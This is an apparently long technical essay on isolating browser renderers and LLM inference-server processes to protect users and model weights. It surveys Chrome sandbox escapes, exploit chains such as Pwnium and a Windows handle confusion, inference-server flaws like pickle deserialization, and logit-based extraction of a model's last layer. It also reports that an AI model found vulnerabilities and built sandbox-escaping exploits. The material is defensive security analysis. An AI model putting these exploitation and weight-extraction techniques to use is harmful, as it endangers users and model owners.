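Android phones usually have less memory than desktop computers, and users tend to have one active tab, so frames have fewer chances to share a renderer. Chrome 77 began by isolating only sites where the user had entered a password, which the Chromium Blog said took 3–5% more memory. A list of sites where mobile users often enter passwords gave new users some protection from the start. Google later added sites that people log into with an account from another company and sites that send a particular security header. On iPhones and iPads, Chrome uses Apple's WebKit engine, which can't run embedded frames in separate processes.

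On Android, sites that don't require their own process share unlocked renderers. The browser process therefore needs an additional rule, which Chromium's developers call a citadel check, to stop an unlocked renderer from accessing data from a site that does require its own process. The rule protects a bank's isolated site from a hostile page, but it doesn't protect sites in the same renderer from each other. Chromium's overview still describes the checks that detect and end a misbehaving renderer as limited to desktop platforms.

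Chrome has started to separate pages by origin, a finer division than by site. It now ignores changes to document.domain unless a site opts out, which removes the main reason for keeping subdomains together. Chrome can therefore give each origin its own renderer, but this isn't a security guarantee, according to the Chromium project, because Chrome may still put several origins from one site in the same process. Administrators can list origins that must have their own process. Isolating every origin remains an experimental setting that needs more processes and may slow the browser.

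## Chrome: sandbox escapes since 2008

Site isolation limits what an attacker can read from a compromised renderer. To install malware or open the user's files, the attacker also has to escape the renderer's sandbox. Google's announcements of Chrome bugs that attackers exploited before a fix was available are the main public evidence of how well the sandbox has worked.

### The yearly count

Nobody detected an exploited zero-day in Chrome between 2015 and 2018. Google (2022) doubted that there had been none, since investigators see only part of what attackers do. The count reached a record 14 in 2021, according to *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021* (Stone, 2022). Annual counts since then have been lower and surprisingly steady.

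| Year | Chrome zero-days exploited in attacks |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 14 |
| 2022 | 8 by 25 November |
| 2023 | 8 |
| 2024 | 7 |
| 2025 | 8, possibly including some that researchers only demonstrated |
| 2026 | 8 by 10 November |

The 2022 figure comes from WinBuzzer (2022). SecurityWeek and The Hacker News (2025) reported Google's counts for 2023 and 2024. *New Chrome Zero-Day (CVE-2026-2441) Under Active Attack* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the figure for 2025, and *Chrome Update Patches Exploited XML Zero-Day, Eighth This Year* (Kovacs, 2026) reports the eighth exploited zero-day of 2026. Google mentioned no new attacks in its large release of 1 December, according to PCQuest's *Chrome patches 229 security flaws*.

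All these figures are minimums and can grow after publication. Stone counted 58 zero-days across all vendors' products for 2021, but Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023) gives 69 for the same year, presumably because investigators had found more since.

Charrier and colleagues report that browsers accounted for less than 10% of the 90 zero-days of 2025, a historic low. That is at most eight, which would leave none for Safari or Firefox if Chrome alone had eight, so the two counts must follow different rules. Charrier and colleagues think the low share shows that hardening browsers works. They also think attackers have become better at hiding, which would lower the count even if attacks were just as frequent.

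### Do attackers need more bugs?

In 2022 the Chrome team offered four explanations for the rising count. Browser makers had become more open about attacks, and attackers were probably focusing more on Chrome. Browsers had also grown almost as complicated as operating systems, which gave them more bugs. Finally, the team argued that its own defences had raised the count, because attackers now needed more bugs to get the same result.

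Google says that with site isolation, a single bug is "almost never sufficient to do anything really bad". An attacker often needs one bug to take over the renderer and another to get into the browser process or the operating system. If every attack takes two bugs instead of one, the number of exploited bugs doubles even if the number of attacks stays the same.

This reasoning is sound, but it explains little of the 2021 record. Stone classes 10 of that year's 14 bugs as ways to run code in a renderer and only 2 as sandbox escapes. Of the other two, one leaked information and one opened web pages in Android apps other than Chrome. A longer chain would add sandbox escapes and information leaks, but excluding those three bugs still leaves 11.

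Better detection probably explains more of the rise. The number of people and organisations credited with reporting exploited zero-days in any product doubled that year, from 10 to 20. More open disclosure can hardly explain Chrome's rise, because Chrome had been labelling exploited bugs for years. It did raise the industry-wide total, since Apple and Android had just begun to label theirs.

One bug is still enough when the compromised process already has access to the data the attacker wants, as a webmail renderer does. Charrier and colleagues describe such an attack outside the browser, on a Samsung service that scans the photos on a phone. The service decoded the photos in its own process without a sandbox, which breaks Chrome's Rule of 2. Attackers exploited one memory error in the decoder and gained access to all the phone's images and videos.

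### Where the exploited bugs were

An attacker who can compromise a renderer in ten ways still has to escape the sandbox, and the 2021 list contains only two sandbox escapes. The missing escapes may have used bugs in Windows or Android, which Stone counts separately, or investigators may never have found them. Charrier and colleagues note that researchers have sometimes recovered only one bug from an exploit chain.

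The record for 2026 is similarly one-sided:

| Month | Component | Process |
|---|---|---|
| February | CSS, the code for page styles | Renderer |
| March | V8, the JavaScript engine | Renderer |
| March | Skia, a graphics library | Unclear |
| April | Dawn, which gives pages access to the GPU | GPU process |
| June | V8 | Renderer |
| September | V8, two bugs | Renderer |
| November | XML | Renderer |

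The Hacker News reported that the February bug let an attacker run code only inside the sandbox, and the same was true of the March bug in V8, according to CUHK's *Google Chrome Skia and V8 Vulnerabilities (CVE-2026-3909 & CVE-2026-3910)*. International Business Times Australia's *Google Patches Eighth Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (2026) covers the June bug. Underhill's *Google’s Chrome Update Patches Sixth Zero-Day Exploited in 2026* (2026) and Markovic's *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026) cover the two September bugs. The bug in Dawn helped only attackers who had already compromised a renderer, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Active Exploitation of Zero-Day Vulnerability in Google Chrome* (2026).

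As reported, at most two of the eight attacks could therefore have taken an attacker beyond the renderer. The other six may each have had a second part that nobody reported, so the sandbox did not necessarily stop them.

The November bug was in libxslt, a library from 1999 that turns XML documents into web pages. Information Age's *Melbourne researcher discovers Chrome bug in 27yo code* reports that an attacker could have used the bug to read or change data the renderer could access, but would generally have needed another bug to install malware. Google had announced in October 2025 that it would drop the library because such old and complex code is prone to memory errors. Chrome stopped using libxslt on 17 November 2026, about a week after the fix.

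Google has also tried to make whole classes of bug useless to attackers. In 2023, for the first time since Google began detecting Chrome zero-days, none was a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. Google's *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* credits this to a defence called MiraclePtr. But at least three of the eight bugs of 2026 were use-after-frees, in the CSS, Dawn and XML code.

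Escapes through the operating system often don't appear in Chrome's count. In one attack from 2025, the exploit went from a compromised renderer directly to a privileged Android service, bypassing the browser process and its checks on requests. When the service unpacked a malformed message, a memory error in Android's runtime gave the attacker system-level rights.

### Six bugs at Pwnium

Google held its first Pwnium contest in March 2012 and offered $60,000 for a full compromise of Chrome. One of the two winners, known as Pinkie Pie, combined six bugs. The Chromium Blog described them that May in *A Tale of Two Pwnies*.

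The chain started with a bug in prerendering, which loads a page before the user opens it. The bug let an ordinary web page run Native Client code, compiled programs that Chrome otherwise accepted only from installed apps and extensions. Native Client had its own tight sandbox, but its programs could send low-level commands to the GPU process, which handles graphics for all the renderers. An arithmetic error in the code that read these commands let Pinkie Pie take over the GPU process.

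The GPU process had more rights than a renderer but couldn't install software. From there, Pinkie Pie impersonated a renderer that was allowed to manage browser extensions. The remaining bugs made Chrome install an extension without asking the user. The extension contained an NPAPI plug-in, which ran outside the sandbox.

The decisive failure was in how Chrome identified its own processes. The browser process accepted an attacker's messages as coming from a trusted renderer, then carried out a request that this renderer was allowed to make. The attack needed no kernel bug, because Chrome already had a legitimate way to run code outside the sandbox. Sergey Glazunov, the other winner, used no memory corruption.

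Google blocked both exploits within 24 hours, but it took until 2015 to remove NPAPI, which had given the attacker the last step.

### A handle with two meanings

In March 2025, two researchers at the security company Kaspersky reported a sandbox escape, CVE-2025-2783, that attackers were already using. Security Affairs describes it as an error on Windows in Mojo, the library Chrome's processes use to exchange messages. Spies had used the flaw to deliver malware, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Zero-day Vulnerability in Google Chrome* (2025).

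On Windows, Chrome's processes pass each other handles to open files and other objects. A renderer can't copy a handle into another process, so a more privileged process copies it instead. Most handles refer to one particular object, but Windows reserves a few values whose meaning depends on which process or thread uses them. One of these refers to the thread that is currently running.

Windows has a special handle value that refers to whichever thread uses it. If a renderer sends this value to a privileged process that treats it as an ordinary handle, Windows interprets it as a thread of the privileged process. Chrome failed to check for this case, so a compromised renderer could obtain a handle to that thread, which attackers could use to inject code into a process outside the sandbox.

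The broker granted a right that it should have withheld, although the sandbox's restrictions on the renderer all worked. A memory-safe language would not have prevented this, because the program read the value correctly but interpreted it wrongly. After the announcement, Mozilla's developers checked Firefox and found a similar mistake in its message-passing code.

Charrier and colleagues class this as an escape through the operating system and conclude that none of the browser escapes discovered in 2025 was generic to the sandbox. The attack depended on a peculiarity of Windows, but the missing check was in Chrome's own code, and Google fixed it with a Chrome update. The conclusion may therefore make the boundary look stronger than it was.

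### The GPU process

Three of the other escapes that Charrier and colleagues examined went through graphics code. Web pages can draw three-dimensional scenes and run calculations on the GPU. The renderer isn't allowed to use the graphics driver, so it sends its commands to the GPU process. There, a library called ANGLE checks and translates them for the device. Part of the driver, a library from the chip maker, runs inside the GPU process, and the rest runs in the kernel.

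CVE-2025-6558 affected the library for Mali GPUs, which many Android phones use. Chrome accepted a sequence of graphics commands in which one command changed a block of memory while an earlier operation was still using it. The library then wrote past the end of the block, and an attacker could take over the GPU process. Google added a check to ANGLE that rejects the sequence.

The check on requests from the renderer failed. OpenSSH's monitor had a similar flaw in 2015, but it handles only a few types of request in a fixed order. A page can send Chrome's GPU process a long stream of commands in almost any order, and the effect of each command may depend on many earlier ones.

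Attackers who took over the GPU process still had to escape it, because it also runs with restricted rights. Charrier and colleagues saw attackers use CVE-2025-6558 together with a bug in the renderer and another in the Linux kernel's timers. In a second chain, on phones with Qualcomm's Adreno GPUs, attackers combined bugs in the renderer, the GPU library and the kernel part of the driver. Those three bugs have CVE numbers from 2024, 2025 and 2023, so defenders seem to have found them one at a time.

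Several things make the GPU process harder to confine than a renderer:

- A renderer can do most of its work with memory and its existing channels to other processes, but the GPU process must keep calling the driver in the kernel. On Linux, a seccomp filter can allow or refuse the system call that carries these commands. It can't inspect the data to which the call points, so allowing the call exposes much of the driver.
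- On Windows, Chrome can cut renderers off from the kernel's window and graphics code, which the GPU process needs.
- Chip makers write the driver libraries in unsafe languages, and they differ from one phone to another. Chrome's developers can't rewrite them in Rust.
- Renderers for different sites normally share one GPU process, so an attacker who captures it may see what other pages are drawing. Site isolation doesn't help there.

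Normalization helps little here. Graphics commands can't be simplified the way an image file can, because they amount to a program that the driver has to run. ANGLE can reject bad sequences, but it is a large library that handles hostile input itself. On Apple devices, attackers exploited a case in which ANGLE gave the driver the wrong buffer size. According to PCQuest, 5 of the 21 critical bugs that Google fixed on 1 December 2026 were in ANGLE.

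A process that runs a language model depends on a GPU driver in much the same way. It doesn't need a JavaScript engine or an XML parser, but it can't run the model if a sandbox blocks access to the driver.

### What an escape costs

Bug bounties, which software makers pay to people who report vulnerabilities, are a rough guide to the price of an escape. The Pwnium prize of 2012 was $60,000 for a complete chain. In 2024 Google raised its top reward for a Chrome bug to $250,000, about four times as much, for demonstrating code execution outside the sandbox. It paid that amount the following year for a single escape, which used another flaw in the code that passes handles between processes.

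Google pays much less for bug reports that don't demonstrate a sandbox escape. According to Markovic, it paid $2,500 for the report of the seventh zero-day of 2026, a bug in V8. Attackers were already using that bug, so it must have been worth much more to them.

Bounties are a poor measure of what a sandbox escape is worth to an attacker. Google sets them to attract reports, and they depend partly on how much the reporter can prove. A company that sells spyware may pay more, because it can use one exploit against many targets until somebody fixes the bug. RAND's range for the market price of a zero-day goes up to $2.5 million, ten times Google's top reward. Bounties also don't measure the effort of finding the bug. If AI makes escapes easier to find, Google could receive more of them and pay less for each, even if their value to attackers stays the same.

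Price would not stop the attacker that Security Level 5 assumes. That attacker's success depends on whether a usable bug exists and how long it lasts.

### Finding bugs with AI

In March 2026, Mozilla and the AI company Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. In several hundred attempts to exploit them, the model produced working exploits for only two, in a test environment without the browser's sandbox.

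A month later, Anthropic published *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, about a newer model. When Anthropic repeated the test with the Firefox bugs, the model produced a working exploit 181 times. These exploits still ran without the sandbox, but Anthropic also described one browser exploit in which the model linked four vulnerabilities and escaped both the renderer and operating system sandboxes. Mozilla then announced in *The zero-days are numbered* that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities the same model had found.

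Chrome's updates have stayed large since July, with 230 fixes in one September release and 229 on 1 December. According to PCQuest, Anthropic's AI-assisted research had found 62 of the bugs fixed by version 156. Anthropic researcher Xinyang Ge reported 10 of the 21 critical bugs fixed in the December release, although Google did not say that Claude had found all 10.

Attackers can also use AI to search for bugs. If AI makes each bug ten times cheaper to find, an exploit chain that needs three bugs also becomes ten times cheaper. A chain still costs more than a single bug, but a criminal group may be able to afford an attack that once required a state's budget.

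Faster repair affects an exploit chain more than a single bug, because fixing any one bug breaks the chain. Suppose, to take invented figures, that each of three bugs has a 90% chance of staying unfixed for a month, independently of the others. The whole chain then has about a 73% chance of surviving the month. If defenders search better and cut each bug's chance to 50%, the chain's chance falls to 12.5%. An attacker with spare bugs can replace the one that was fixed, but defences that require several bugs still gain a real advantage from faster repair.

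The advantage depends on how soon users install the fixes. In November 2026, Google fixed the exploited XML bug three days after receiving a report. Clubic's *Google corrige une rare faille critique dans Chrome* reports that in late August Google found a critical bug in Variations, the component that turns Chrome's experimental features on and off, but didn't fix it until 23 November. The bug could have let a malicious page run code outside the sandbox, though Google knew of no attacks. Google planned to distribute the update over the following days or weeks.

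Publishing a fix creates another risk, because Chromium's source code is public and attackers can work out the bug from the repair. In 2022, Google said it had cut the time between adding a fix to the code and releasing it to users from 35 days to an average of 18. With AI, attackers may need only hours to turn a fix into an exploit, as some did with OpenSSH in 2026. Graphics drivers and phone kernels often take longer to repair than Chrome because their fixes have to pass through chip and phone makers. Both of the GPU chains from 2025 ended in the kernel.

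Mozilla argues that a program contains a finite number of bugs, so defenders who can find nearly all of them will eventually win. This is plausible for code that seldom changes, but browsers constantly gain new features, and the hundreds of fixes in each Chrome release are not yet evidence that bugs are running out. The steady count of exploited bugs doesn't show whether Mozilla is right, because successful defence and better-hidden attacks would affect the count in the same way.

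In its assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic expects that defences will weaken against attackers with AI if they work mainly by making exploitation tedious, while hard barriers should remain valuable. A sandbox that makes the attacker find one more bug is a hard barrier only if the code behind the boundary has no bug that the attacker can use. The browser process is too large for anyone to be confident of that, and a compromised renderer can also attack the GPU process and the kernel.

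## Dividing an inference server

In vLLM, the API server handles requests from the network, the GPU workers hold the weights, and the engine core sits between them. An attacker who compromises the API server is therefore still two processes away from the weights. The protection this gives depends on what rights each process has and what it accepts from the others.

### How vLLM's processes communicate

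The API server sends token IDs, the integers the tokenizer produces, to the engine core through ZeroMQ, a library for passing messages between programs. According to *vLLM V1 EngineCore & IPC Architecture*, the messages use msgpack, a compact format for numbers, strings and lists. They also carry settings, such as the maximum length of the answer, and data from any images. The engine core sends batches of work to the workers, and the generated tokens return by the same route. In an installation with several engines, every API server connects to every engine core, so an attacker who takes control of one API server can send messages to all the engine cores.

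The API server and the engine core also have to keep some shared state consistent. To avoid sending an image twice, the API server records which images the engine core has stored, and both update their records in step. GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Vllm package* describes a bug in which a rejected request put the records out of step, and a later request for the same image then caused an error in the engine core. The API server was working as its developers intended when this happened, and an attacker who controls it can put the records out of step at will.

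A process boundary separates privileges only if the operating system gives the two sides different rights and the more privileged side checks what it receives. Separate user accounts would keep a compromised API server from opening the weight file, but it could still send messages to the other processes. vLLM's *Security* warns that all communication between machines is insecure by default and must run on an isolated network. PyTorch's distributed computing library, which vLLM uses even on a single machine, accepts connections from anywhere without authenticating them.

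vLLM can also use Ray to spread its workers over several machines. Anyone who can connect to a Ray cluster can run code on all of its machines, so vLLM treats the whole cluster as one trust domain. By default it even copies nearly all of the main process's environment variables, which may include passwords for cloud storage, to the workers. This is a reasonable design if the network keeps attackers out, but privilege separation has to work after an attacker has captured one of the processes.

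### Messages that could run code

The clearest boundary failure in these servers came from pickle, Python's built-in method for turning an object into bytes and back. A pickle can make the program that loads it call functions, so a hostile one can run an attacker's code. In 2024, the security company Oligo found that Meta's Llama Stack loaded pickles from ZeroMQ connections without checking who had sent them. Oligo's *ShadowMQ* reports that several other servers had the same flaw because developers had copied code between projects. For example, the vulnerable file in SGLang, another popular open-source server, begins with "Adapted from vLLM".

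| Server | Response |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced pickle with JSON |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced pickle with msgpack |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | Added a cryptographic check of the sender |
| vLLM | Made a new engine without the flaw the default |
| SGLang | Made incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research system | Made no fix |

vLLM's developers chose not to repair the flaw in their old engine, according to the project's own advisory (OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2017*), though Oligo counts it as fixed. That engine was already off by default, the repair would have been invasive, and only installations that split a model across several machines were at risk.

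The repairs at Meta and Nvidia differ greatly in how well they support privilege separation. Nvidia's check uses a secret key to confirm that a message came from another part of the server, which stops an outsider who finds an open port. But an attacker who captures a process that has the key can sign a malicious pickle, and the receiver will load it. JSON and msgpack describe only data, so even an authenticated attacker can't use them to send a program.

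Splitting an inference server for speed can create new places where it loads Python objects unsafely. Orca Security found this flaw in SGLang's multimodal generation and in its disaggregation feature, which divides inference between machines. Anyone who could reach either feature over the network could run code without logging in. vLLM had a similar flaw in a channel that moves cached results between machines. Administrators could give the channel a private network address, but according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-567*, PyTorch ignored that address for part of the channel and listened on every network interface.

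### A shared-memory name in Triton

Researchers at the security company Wiz found a way to bypass the separation between processes in Nvidia's Triton Inference Server. Its Python backend has one component that receives requests and a separate process that loads and runs the model. The two communicate through a region of shared memory with a long random name.

Triton also lets clients use shared memory to avoid sending large arrays over the network. A client names an existing region, and the server reads inputs from it or writes results to it. Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* describes how a very large request produced an error message containing the full name of the private region that the two processes use to exchange messages. Because Triton didn't check who owned a region, an attacker could register this one as their own, then read and change the messages through ordinary inference requests.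 Wiz says this could lead to complete control of the server and theft of its models, though it withheld the last steps of the attack. Nvidia fixed the flaws in August 2025.

GCVE (2025) classifies the first flaw as an error message that reveals sensitive information. The flaw mattered because only the secrecy of the name kept clients out of the region. OpenSSH's monitor avoids this problem by passing its child an open terminal instead of a name. Triton's processes could share memory in the same way, without a name that a client can supply.

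### Decoders and chat templates

A bug in vLLM's handling of images and video shows how much hostile input reaches the API server. When a client sent an invalid image, the image library's error message contained a memory address, and vLLM returned the message to the client. NIST's *CVE-2026-22778 Detail* reports that this cut the number of guesses needed to locate memory from 4 billion to about eight. An attacker could combine the leak with a memory error in a JPEG2000 decoder. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the attacker could then run any command on a server with a video model by sending it a malicious video address, and a default installation didn't require a login.

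vLLM fixed this in version 0.14.1 by removing memory addresses from error messages. The repair missed some messages, including those in an interface that imitates Anthropic's. Chrome's Rule of 2 would not have allowed this decoder in that process.

SGLang had a comparable problem with chat templates. A chat template is a short program, distributed with a model, that arranges a conversation into a single prompt. Templates are written in Jinja, a language that can reach Python's own functions unless the server restricts it. In CVE-2026-5760, SGLang rendered templates for one of its endpoints without that restriction, so a template in a downloaded model file could run code on the server. A company that serves only its own model faces less risk because it writes its own template. Still, formatting a conversation doesn't require the weights, so it doesn't need to happen in a process that can access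 them.

### A possible division

vLLM already includes most of the pieces for a better division. vLLM's *Renderer APIs* describes a front end that turns requests into token IDs on a machine without a GPU. The engine can run in a mode that accepts token IDs and returns token IDs, and vLLM's *Derenderer APIs* covers a third step that turns those back into text. The stated reasons are to save GPU machines for GPU work and to let other projects reuse the front end. Security isn't among them.

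To turn this into privilege separation, the developers would have to treat the front end as the untrusted part, which an attacker may already control. The weight holder, the part with plaintext weights in memory, would run the model and choose the next token:

| Component | Side | What crosses the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Web server and logins | Untrusted part | Nothing |
| Chat templates and tokenizer | Untrusted part | Token IDs, inward |
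| Image, audio and video decoders | Untrusted part, each in its own sandbox | Plain pixels or sound samples, inward |
| Scheduler | Weight holder | Length limits and cancellations, inward |
| Vision model, language model and sampling | Weight holder | Chosen token IDs, outward |
| Conversion to text and detection of tool calls | Untrusted part | Nothing |

The weights would never cross the boundary. A token ID fits in four bytes, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens takes only 400 kilobytes. An inference server is closer to OpenSSH than to Chrome in this respect, because its requests and answers are short even though the secret is very large.

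The operating system would have to enforce the division. The two parts need different user accounts, with only the weight holder's account able to read the weight file. The untrusted part can run in a sandbox that blocks access to other files and the GPU. On Linux, developers can do all this with features that OpenSSH and Chrome already use.

Where to put the scheduler is a harder choice. It doesn't need the weights, so moving it out of the process that holds them would reduce the amount of trusted code. But the scheduler decides which blocks of GPU memory each request uses, so a compromised scheduler could make the model read or overwrite the wrong block. The process that holds the weights would have to check every instruction from the scheduler, and those checks might be nearly as complicated as the scheduler itself.

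GitLab's list gives a rough idea of how much the division would help. About 22 of the 37 vLLM advisories it lists for 2026 concern code that could move to the untrusted part, such as media decoders, web endpoints and file downloads. That share is similar to the two thirds that Provos and colleagues estimated for OpenSSH and Barth and colleagues counted for Chrome, but it is weaker evidence because several advisories describe variants of one bug and most of the bugs only crash or overload the server.

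The other bugs include errors in the code that runs on the GPU. An integer overflow in one routine could put one user's answer into another user's response. Another routine left part of its output unfilled, so the result could contain whatever was in GPU memory before. A boundary around the weight holder can't prevent bugs like these, because the faulty code has to work with the weights.

### What the weight holder must check

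Fixed arrays of integers are easy to parse, but a well-formed array can still be harmful. vLLM's definition of the request message rejects negative token IDs. The weight holder must also reject IDs beyond the end of the vocabulary and check that the fields are consistent with one another. In one vLLM bug, a user typed the text of the special tokens that mark where an image belongs, without attaching an image. The tokenizer produced valid IDs, and the worker crashed when it looked for the missing image data.

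Clients can also require an answer to match a pattern, such as valid JSON or a regular expression. vLLM compiles the pattern into rules about which tokens may come next. Some short expressions take an extremely long time to compile, and GitLab lists several cases in which such an expression hung the engine. The untrusted part could compile the pattern and send the weight holder a table with one bit for every token in each state, or 16 kilobytes per state for a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. A complicated pattern produces a large table, but the weight holder can check it with simple bounds tests, and a wrong table affects only the form of that client's answer.

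Turning tokens back into text outside the process that holds the weights makes it harder to end an answer at a phrase the client chooses, because an engine without a tokenizer can't recognize the phrase. vLLM's separate text converter rejects such requests for streamed answers, since it can't take back words it has already sent.

Streaming also becomes slow when vLLM has to separate tool calls or hidden reasoning from the visible answer. Its parsers can't save their internal state between calls, so each new piece of output is sent to the converter with all the earlier ones, and the converter parses everything again. The total data sent grows with the square of the answer's length. OpenSSH had similar trouble moving zlib's compression state between processes. The problem is easier to fix in vLLM because dividing the server for security doesn't require the converter to discard its state, so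 one untrusted process could parse each answer from beginning to end.

### Images

Most of the difficult items are larger than a token. The vision model turns a picture into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that the language model processes alongside text. vLLM's *Encoder Disaggregation for Scalable Multimodal Model Serving* describes running the vision model on separate machines and passing the embeddings through shared storage. This can improve performance, but if the vision model's weights are valuable, a second process now holds weights that need protection, and the shared storage becomes part of the boundary interface.

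Sending pixels is simpler than sending embeddings. A user in the vLLM forum discussion *Compressed Multimodal embeddings inputs* reports about 2 megabytes of embeddings for one photograph of 384 by 384 pixels. At three bytes each, the pixels take 442 kilobytes. The untrusted part could decode the file and send a plain bitmap, as Chrome's renderers do with icons. The weight holder would then run the vision model, accepting bitmaps in only a few sizes and never receiving the original file.

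Existing software doesn't always keep decoding out of the process that holds the weights. In one mode of Dynamo, NVIDIA's system for running inference across many machines, the worker receives either media that the front end has decoded or a reference to the original image. If it receives a reference, the worker has to fetch and decode the file itself, which puts the most dangerous code back in the process with the weights.

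Some servers let clients submit embeddings instead of text. vLLM loaded these with a general PyTorch function that also accepted sparse arrays, which list only their nonzero values. In 2025, a malformed sparse array could corrupt the server's memory. The developers turned on PyTorch's consistency checks while loading such arrays, but the switch applied to the whole process, so when one request contained two arrays, finishing the first could turn the checks off for the second. Even a valid sparse array of a few hundred bytes can expand to hundreds of gigabytes. A weight holder could refuse client embeddings or accept only ordinary dense arrays of a fixed size.

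### Adapters and cached attention state

A LoRA adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour for a particular use. vLLM can load adapters while it is running, but its documentation warns that this is insecure and should be limited to trusted administrators. The server has to parse the adapter file and use its contents in the model's calculations. An attacker who chose those contents freely might design an adapter that makes the outputs reveal more about the original weights. It is safer for the weight holder to keep a list of approved adapters, check a signature on each one, and let the untrusted part select an adapter only by number.

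Cached attention state is much larger. For every token, each layer of the model computes vectors called keys and values, which the server keeps so that it doesn't have to recompute them for the next token. For Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, the cache takes up about half a megabyte per token, because each of the 126 layers produces 16 vectors of 128 two-byte numbers. Servers often move the cache to ordinary memory, disks or other machines to free space on the GPUs.

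The cache reveals information about the weights. In the first layer, each cached key is the product of a weight matrix and a vector that depends only on the token and its position. Someone who collected these keys for many tokens could learn a good deal about the matrix and the vectors. The weight holder should therefore encrypt and authenticate the cache before it leaves the GPU machines. The untrusted part can store and return the encrypted blocks, but it can't read them or substitute altered ones.

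Shared caches also leak users' data. If two prompts start with the same text, the server can reuse the stored state and answer the second sooner. According to vLLM's documentation, researchers could tell almost perfectly from the response time whether another user's prompt had begun with the same eight tokens. To prevent this, vLLM can mix a secret value for each customer into the cache's index. Sharing a cache weakens privacy but doesn't help a thief get the weights, so operators can decide whether to allow it independently of how they protect the weights.

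### Evidence from other divided programs

Ahad, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested a similar division for data-processing programs in *FreePart*. They observed that programs built on frameworks such as OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow tend to work in phases. FreePart sorts the framework's functions into four groups, for loading, processing, displaying and storing data, and runs each group in its own process. It forwards the main program's function calls to the right process, copies data only when another process needs it, and write-protects data from earlier phases.

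In tests on 23 applications, FreePart stopped attacks that used 18 real vulnerabilities and slowed the programs by 3.68% on average. This result is encouraging for inference servers, which also load images and run the model in separate phases. However, the applications were much smaller than a language-model server, and stopping known attacks doesn't show whether the new interfaces would withstand an attacker who studies them.

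*Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software* (Lefeuvre, Bădoiu and colleagues, 2023) studies the interfaces between the parts of a divided program. When developers split an existing program into parts that no longer trust each other, a function call from one part to another may come from an attacker. The receiving function may still assume that every pointer is valid and every length is correct. The paper's tool, ConfFuzz, simulates a compromised part by changing the data that crosses a proposed boundary, then checks for memory errors on the other side.

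ConfFuzz found 629 vulnerabilities at 36 possible boundaries in 25 popular applications. The researchers also extracted keys from an isolated part of OpenSSL. The number of functions in an interface did not predict how many vulnerabilities it had, so an interface that accepts only a few kinds of request isn't necessarily safe. The type of data each request carries matters more. If requests carry pointers and complicated objects, the receiver has to trust the sender's memory. Passing copied arrays of integers avoids this.

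vLLM's own split has already produced a bug of this kind. The generate step accepts processed image data and instructions for where to place it in the prompt. GitLab's advisory explains that the engine used them as if they had come from the trusted front end, although any client with access to that endpoint could supply them. The advisory's complaint is that a client could bypass the front end. To protect weights, the engine would have to make the same checks even when the message really does come from the front end.

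### What correct answers reveal

Even a weight holder with no bugs leaks information about the weights, because every answer depends on them. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on some commercial services that recovers the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into logits.

Let *h* be the internal state, a list of *d* numbers, and let *W* be the last layer's matrix, with one row for each of the *v* tokens in the vocabulary. The logits are *z* = *Wh*, so they lie in the same *d*-dimensional subspace for every prompt. This restricts them heavily, since a vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while *d* is only a few thousand.

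The attacker collects the logits for more prompts than the model's width, *d*, as the columns of a matrix *Q* = *WH*, where *W* contains the last layer's weights and *H* contains the unknown internal states. The singular value decomposition of this matrix is *Q* = *UΣVᵀ*, and the number of values in *Σ* that differ clearly from zero is *d*. The product *UΣ* equals *WG* for some invertible matrix *G*, so the attacker has the last layer except for an unknown change of coordinates.

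The services returned log-probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, not the full list of logits. A log-probability is a logit minus a constant that makes all the probabilities add up to one. But clients could add a bias to any token. By raising different tokens into the visible group and correcting for the bias, Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the full list. They recovered the last layers of two small OpenAI models for under $20 and estimated that the same attack on gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. OpenAI and Google changed their services in response.

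Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found the same weakness independently, in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They estimated that gpt-3.5-turbo's internal state had about 4,096 numbers. They also noted that outsiders can use the subspace as a fingerprint to detect that a company has changed its model.

The last layer is a small part of a large model, with about 2.1 billion of the 405 billion weights (0.5%) in Llama 3.1 405B. Nobody has publicly recovered the deeper layers of a production language model in this way. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020) recovered all the weights of much smaller networks, with up to about 100,000 weights. The method used freely chosen numerical inputs and very precise outputs. Embeddings give an attacker far more freedom over inputs than tokens do, which is another reason not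 to let clients submit them.

These results explain why the process that holds the weights should also do the sampling and pass on only the chosen token, which reveals much less than the complete logits. If the untrusted part received complete logits, an attacker who controlled it could find the last layer from slightly more than *d* logit vectors, or about 16,400 for Llama 3.1 405B. A busy server can generate that many tokens in seconds.

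vLLM's current split puts the limit on log-probabilities in the wrong place for this purpose. The engine returns every candidate it has computed, and the text converter removes those the client didn't request. A captured converter would see them all. The weight holder should set the maximum itself, round the values, and refuse requests that combine log-probabilities with a bias. Customers who use log-probabilities to measure a model's confidence would lose some precision.

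No interface can stop people from training another model to imitate the answers they receive, though this takes a large number of answers and usually produces a weaker model. A limit on how much data leaves the weight holder also matters in case an attacker gets inside and tries to send the weights out.

### Why hiding a few layers fails

The trusted code for a complete model is large, and protecting only some of the layers while running the rest in ordinary software would reduce it. Developers had proposed this for phones and similar devices, with selected layers kept in protected hardware and the others run on the device's faster GPU. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea.

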